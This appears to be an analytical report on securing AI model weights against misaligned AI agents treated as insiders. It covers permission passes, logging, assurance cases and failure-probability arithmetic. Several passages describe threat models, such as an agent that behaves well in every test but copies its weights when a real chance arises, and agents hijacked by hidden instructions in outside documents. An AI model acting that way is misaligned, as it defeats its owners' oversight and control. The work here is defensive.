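AI agents now write code, run experiments and manage servers, which requires access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a model with authorised access can do the same harm as a human insider, and that the US government should extend its insider-risk programmes to AI. The paper recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, including by trying to provoke misconduct, and monitoring it afterwards.

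An agent with no bad intentions can also do harm if it follows instructions hidden in a document from outside. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to quarantine all outside data until it passes screening, but they acknowledge that no current screening reliably stops a sophisticated attacker. The owner should therefore assume that an agent that reads outside data may at some point act for an outsider.

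Permissions limit the damage in either case. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance. Suppose an agent has to repair the scheduler. It needs to read the scheduler's logs and propose a change to the code, but it doesn't need to read the weights or install the change itself. The company can give it a pass that allows only the two actions it needs and expires after an hour. A small program outside the agent's control can check every action against the pass.

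An agent that works for several people also needs to be restricted by the permissions of whoever is asking. If an internal assistant can read every document in the company and answers anyone, every employee can in effect read every document. The assistant should open a document only if both it and the employee asking have permission. This rule might have blocked the searches alleged in the OpenAI case.

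Logs let the owner reconstruct what an agent did, provided the agent can't alter them. Just Security recommends logging the inputs and outputs of internal models, because a model can generate sensitive information that no file contains. Logs can't bring back stolen weights, so they help most when something else, such as a limit on outgoing data, slows theft enough to give people time to read them.

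### Why a clean test record proves little

Owners can test an agent much more thoroughly than a person. They can put the same model through thousands of situations, record everything and start again from the same state. If it behaves well in all of 10,000 tests, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its rate of misconduct is below 3 in 10,000. Within that limit, an agent that handles a million tasks a day could misbehave almost 300 times a day.

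As in software testing, the limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and they may not in the cases that matter most. A real chance to copy the weights unnoticed may come up once a year, and testers can only simulate one. An agent that can tell the simulation from a real chance could behave well in every test.

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that a model would betray them in a real case. Let *s* be the chance that such a model fails any one test. A good model never fails, so after *n* clean tests the odds of betrayal are the original odds multiplied by (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If *s* is one in 1,000, then 10,000 clean tests reduce the chance of betrayal to about one in 2 million. If *s* is one in a million, the chance stays at 0.99%. The owner can't learn from the tests which value of *s* is right. Judging people by their conduct raises the same difficulty. For example, the attacker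 who put the backdoor into XZ had first earned the position of maintainer.

Copies of a model make the problem worse. If one employee in 1,000 is corrupt, a company of 10,000 has about ten corrupt employees, each working among honest colleagues. But if a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of being treacherous, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all its copies are treacherous at once. If *q* is the chance that one copy is treacherous, the chance that two copies approving each other's requests are both treacherous is therefore about *q*, instead of *q*². A second model from another developer is better, though it may have learned similar behaviour from similar training data. For the most dangerous actions, at least one approver should be a person.

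### Which grounds can support very high confidence

Evidence about the conduct of people and AI agents cannot justify extreme confidence that they are trustworthy. Even under the National Research Council's overly favourable assumptions about polygraphs, one in every 4,200 people who pass would be a spy. How much confidence an AI agent's clean test record justifies depends on the tests' chance of catching a careful traitor, which is unknown. Evidence of identity can show with extremely high confidence which device signed a request, but the person or program using that device may have changed sides.

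Limits can support very high confidence because they can be stated as general security claims. If a small program enforces an agent's permissions, engineers can try to prove that no sequence of requests from the agent will release the weights. Such a proof would hold whether the agent is loyal or treacherous, so the owner would need confidence only in the proof, the specification and the machine.

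Somebody must still be able to change the limits, repair the enforcing program and replace the hardware. For these few powers, the owner must rely on several approvers with different employers, devices and backgrounds. Requiring their approval could provide very strong protection, but nobody can measure their independence well enough to justify a risk estimate like one in a million. The owner can rely less on their independence by making such changes rare, visible throughout the company and slow to take effect, so that an honest colleague has time to object.

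Limits on access can't keep know-how from researchers, because they have to understand a training method to improve it. An owner might become extremely confident that no single person or AI agent can take the weights, but can't be that confident that nobody will pass on the method.

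## Combining the evidence into one degree of confidence

Suppose an owner has a proof for the gatekeeper, audits of the server, a limit on outgoing data and vetted staff. Each supports a different claim, but the owner wants to know how confident to be that nobody can steal the weights. Engineers who build railways, aircraft and nuclear plants have a similar problem, and many of them use an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is safe or secure.

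### A small case for an inference server

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a case in which an argument divides the top claim into subclaims, each supported by evidence. A side-claim states what else must be true for the subclaims to establish the top claim, usually that the list of subclaims is complete. Engineers attach each doubt to the part of the case it concerns.

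The top claim might be that nobody will copy the full weights out of the inference server, in its present version and configuration, during the next year. The confidence figures below are assumptions.

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outgoing link never carries more than 10⁷ bytes a day | Proof of the limiting circuit, tests of the finished device | Data hidden in the timing of messages | 99% |
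| Nobody can carry the weights out of the building | Encrypted disks, searches at the exit, trial thefts | A guard who helps the thief | 98% |
| The gatekeeper releases weights only with valid approvals | Machine-checked proof, two audits | A requirement missing from the specification | 99% |
| The approvers will refuse a thief's request | Vetting, planted bad requests | One state has recruited two approvers | 97% |
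| Side-claim: there is no other way out | Comparison with RAND's 38 attack methods, attack exercises | A method that nobody has listed | 95% |

In a year the link can carry 3.7 billion bytes, too few even for a trillion bytes of weights compressed a hundredfold.

The argument needs all five claims. At worst, their doubts add up to 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 12%, so the owner can be at least 88% confident in the top claim. If the five are independent, multiplying the confidences gives 88.5%. A better proof that raised confidence in the gatekeeper claim to 99.99% would raise the minimum only to 89%. For 99.9% confidence in the top claim, the five doubts would have to average 0.02%, including the doubts about people and unknown methods, for which no proof exists.

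### Stricter rules for arguments and evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter way to build these cases. The subclaims and side-claim together should guarantee the parent claim, whereas in many older cases the subclaims only make it likely. Any gap then shows up as an unsupported side-claim. The server case would be weaker without its last row, because a reader could overlook that the other four claims cover only the listed ways out.

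Engineers must also separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. When two AI agents read the gatekeeper's code and report no flaw, their report is a measurement, and engineers need a separate justification for concluding from it that the gatekeeper has no flaw.

To judge how much the measurement helps, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely it would be if the conclusion were true and if it were false. One of their measures, which I. J. Good devised, is

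log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)],

where *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the gatekeeper has a flaw, and an AI auditor would miss such a flaw one time in five. A clean audit reduces the chance to 2.2%. If the same model audits the code again and would miss nine in ten of the flaws it missed before, a second clean result reduces the chance only to 2.0%. A different method that would miss half of those flaws reduces it to 1.1%. The owner should therefore look for evidence that would be surprising, given the earlier results, if the claim were false.

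Bloomfield and Rushby use the term *defeater* for a reason why the argument may be wrong. The engineers have to refute each defeater, change the system, or openly accept the defeater as a residual doubt too small to affect the decision. The case is finished when they believe no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. Böhme lists nine obstacles to any security guarantee, which could be used to find defeaters. They include security properties that nobody has thought of, false assumptions, and the endless need for another tool to check each tool.

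### The charge of confirmation bias

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the case missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, argues that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

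Confirmation bias can spread from the builder to the reviewer, who reads the evidence in the order and from the viewpoint that the builder chose. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a system-safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin doubted that this matters so much and asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. Aviation's good results may come more from long experience with similar aircraft than from unbiased reviewers, and AI companies have no comparable experience. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

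Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) also accept the concern in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*. They recommend arguing vigorously against the case and recording each defeater with its answer. A separate team can go further and write a countercase, an argument that the system is insecure. According to the 2020 proposal, this team needs only one strong defeater, just as an attacker needs only one vulnerability. AI agents could make it practical to write a new countercase for every version.

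The remedy is sensible, but its inventors say that its use of countercases and handling of defeaters still need evaluation. A long list of resolved defeaters is also hard to interpret. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to report the number resolved out of the total, such as 17 out of 20, but the proposal does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A biased team could resolve twenty easy defeaters and leave a hard one off the list. The owner should therefore reward outsiders for adding defeaters and let someone other than the builders decide which defeaters are resolved.

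### Which doubts add and which multiply

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in an assurance case. They got implausible results from every method by slightly changing its inventors' examples, and found little evidence that any such method would give trustworthy results in practice.

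Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, responded with a method in which the formula depends on why a claim has several subclaims. They no longer recommend adding up the doubts as a general rule, because the result is often far too pessimistic. When the subclaims deal with separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in each subclaim, weighted by its hazard's share of the risk. In their example, three hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the engineers are 90%, 95% and 80% confident of handling them, which gives an average of 90.5%.

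An average suits hazards that arise by chance, but a thief can try all three routes and use whichever is open. All three subclaims must therefore hold, and the owner can be only 65% confident that they do, or 68% if the subclaims are independent. Adding the doubts is the safer choice for a security claim.

When several pieces of evidence support the same claim and their errors are independent, the doubts they leave can be multiplied together. If tests justify 95% confidence and a separate analysis justifies 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the resulting 99.5% by their confidence that the errors are independent. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.6%, which is lower than the tests justified alone. This seems too harsh, because the tests still justify 95% confidence even if the errors are not independent. A fairer figure is 0.9 × 99.5% +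 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

None of these formulas determines how much doubt an owner should accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that the method's inventors leave such thresholds to its users.

### The probability of perfection

Some programs are small enough that they may have no critical flaw. A component's probability of perfection is the degree of belief that it has no flaw of a stated kind. A valid proof raises this probability, but not to 100%, because the specification may be wrong.

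This belief greatly increases the confidence that a clean test record justifies. Littlewood and Strigini's tester, who gave no weight to perfection, could put only a 1-in-11 chance on ten more clean years after the first. A tester who begins 95% sure that the program is perfect can put at least a 95% chance on them, because a perfect program never fails and a clean year can only strengthen the belief. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this kind of prior confidence allows regulators to certify airliners that nobody could test for long enough.

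*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) used the idea to combine two different safeguards. One of the two researchers had worked on the approval of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is perfect. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down.

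Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let pfd_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pnp_B the probability that B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The whole system fails only if both channels fail, which requires A to fail on this demand and B to be imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
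3. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about B, so it reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

*P*(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pfd_A × pnp_B.

With pfd_A = 10⁻³ and pnp_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. The failure probabilities of two ordinary channels cannot be multiplied this way, because a demand that makes one fail is often difficult for the other too.

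The formula treats both numbers as known, but a misunderstanding that affects both channels could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding 10⁻⁵ for such common causes, which doubles the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Povyakalo continued this work in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (2013). Their related rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% sure that pfd_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that pnp_B is too, they can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

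Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pnp_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them.

### When an attacker picks the demand

Suppose a request for the weights needs approval from two programs. The first, channel A, is a large access-control system that also manages accounts and quotas. The second, channel B, is the small, proved gatekeeper. If A wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 random bad requests and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, a random bad request has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through.

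An attacker instead looks for a request that A wrongly approves, and one almost certainly exists for a program of that size. The factor of 10⁻³ then becomes practically 1 and the bound rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², so the owner is in effect relying on the gatekeeper alone.

A second small, proved program in place of A would help, but the multiplication still fails. The chance that both programs are flawed is

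*P*(A flawed) × *P*(B flawed | A flawed),

and the second factor need not equal pnp_B. A flaw in A may be a sign that the standard both programs follow is ambiguous, or that the proof tool both teams used has a defect. If each program has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent. If one in ten of A's flaws has a cause that also affects B, the chance rises to about 1 in 900. If every cause is shared, it is 1 in 100. Two human approvers present the same difficulty.

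Two flawed programs may still be safe together if no single request gets past both. The owner shouldn't count on this, since an attacker who takes over one program's machine through one flaw can then attack the other program separately. Pairing a program with a physical limit on outgoing data is better than pairing two programs, because a program and a physical limit share fewer possible causes of failure.

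### How often separate versions share their errors

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence program. Over a million test inputs, the programs had an average failure rate of about 0.07%, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 130 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

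This can happen even if the programmers don't copy each other. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version independently fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs. That is still a tenth as often as a single version fails, so a second version is useful. Littlewood and Rushby make the same point about Knight and Leveson's results, where the average benefit was considerable, although we can't tell from those results how much any particular system would gain.

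AI models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of multiple-choice results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to each question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

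Exam questions are only indirect evidence about code audits. An owner can test auditors directly by planting flaws in code. Suppose two AI auditors each miss 20 of 200 planted flaws. If their errors were independent, they would have about two misses in common. If they have 12 in common, the second auditor caught only eight of the 20 flaws that the first one missed, or 40%, although it catches 90% overall. The owner should use the 40% when calculating how much confidence a second clean audit adds, though real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

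### Earlier attempts to certify high assurance

Governments have tried to turn such evidence into a single grade. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, which sorted computer systems into seven classes. The highest, A1, required a mathematical model of the security policy, a formal specification of the design, and a proof that the design followed the policy. Developers also had to search for hidden channels that could leak secrets. They needed only an informal argument that the code matched the design, so the seL4 proof goes further than A1.

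Very few products reached A1. Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications processor, was the first. Digital Equipment Corporation built a secure hypervisor for its VAX computers to meet A1, but cancelled it in 1990 before selling it. Too few customers wanted it to justify the cost, and export controls restricted foreign sales. Buyers would also have had to accept older technology and missing features, because the developers had to specify and examine everything they added.

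The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s. Its levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design and extensive testing. A certificate covers only the security claims that the maker chose to have evaluated, under stated assumptions, so a buyer has to read the claims as well as the grade. For many years, countries in the main international agreement recognised each other's certificates only up to EAL4, so a maker gained little abroad by paying for EAL7.

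Most products that have reached EAL7 are small, such as Fox-IT's data diode, which has very little to verify. At the rule-of-thumb price of $1,000 a line for high-assurance certification, 10,000 lines would cost $10 million and a million lines $1 billion. AI can reduce the work of writing proofs, but evaluators still have to judge the claims, and makers still need customers who will accept fewer features. Owners of valuable model weights may be such customers.

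### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of a whole company, including its hardware, information security and decision-making. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems. As the level rises, they take less for granted and examine more of the company.

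| Scale | What increases with the level | Highest level | State of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Security features and rigour of the design | A1, a formally verified design | A handful of products |
| Common Criteria | Rigour of the evaluation | EAL7, a formally verified and tested design | Few products, mostly small |
| AI Assurance Levels | Independence from the company's own word | AAL-4, where auditors can rule out significant deception | AAL-1 is the peak of current practice |
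| RAND's security levels | Strength of the attacker | SL5, the top operations of the most capable states | Nobody claims to have reached SL5 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing.

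An AAL measures how much outsiders can trust an audit, not how secure the company is. An AAL-4 audit could reliably show that a company's security is poor, and an owner with excellent private evidence might have no audit that outsiders can trust. In the server case, an independent audit mainly reduces the suspicion that the owner's evidence is false or selective.

### What each change does to the claim

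Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A simple calculation shows how quickly confidence can fall. Let *ε* be the chance that an update adds a critical flaw that nobody catches before release. If the owner starts with confidence *P*₀ and does no further checks, confidence after *n* updates is

*P*₀(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With *P*₀ = 99%, *ε* = 1 in 1,000 and one update a day, confidence falls to 96% after a month, 90% after 100 days and 69% after a year. To lose only one percentage point in a year, the owner would need an *ε* of about 1 in 36,000.

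After a change, the owner can restore confidence by repeating the checks it affects. The assurance case helps engineers find these checks because it links each piece of evidence to the claims that depend on it. They start at whatever changed and follow the links up to the top claim, re-examining every step and side-claim on the way.

| What changes | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The gatekeeper's code | Its proof, the audit of the changed parts, and whether the specification still fits its purpose |
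| The compiler | The match between source and machine code |
| An accelerator or its driver | The model of the machine, and the limits on which memory the device can reach |
| A feature, such as video input | The trusted computing base, and the side-claim that the list of attack routes is complete |
| An approver or an AI agent | Permissions, and what the new approver has in common with the others |
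| Nothing in the system, but researchers publish a new attack | Every claim that assumed the attack was impossible |

A proof checker can recheck proofs after every update, usually with little effort. It is harder to notice when other evidence becomes outdated. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that judges test results and worked well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, the program's past success isn't evidence that it judges results correctly against the new requirements, so tests can keep passing even when they no longer provide evidence that the system meets them.

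A discovered flaw can also lower confidence by more than an ordinary update would. Under Littlewood and Rushby's rules, a failure during the final testing of a possibly perfect channel disproves the claim that the channel is perfect, and the developers must replace all of it. Patching the flaw would still leave reason to doubt the methods that missed it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest listing the assumptions behind each audit finding and having the finding expire automatically when one of them fails. They combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major releases or incidents and constant automatic monitoring of configurations. For the inference server, the key service could enforce the expiry rule by withholding the weights' decryption key from any version whose checks are incomplete. An emergency repair would then have to wait for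 its checks, so the owner should keep an older approved version with fewer features ready to run in the meantime.
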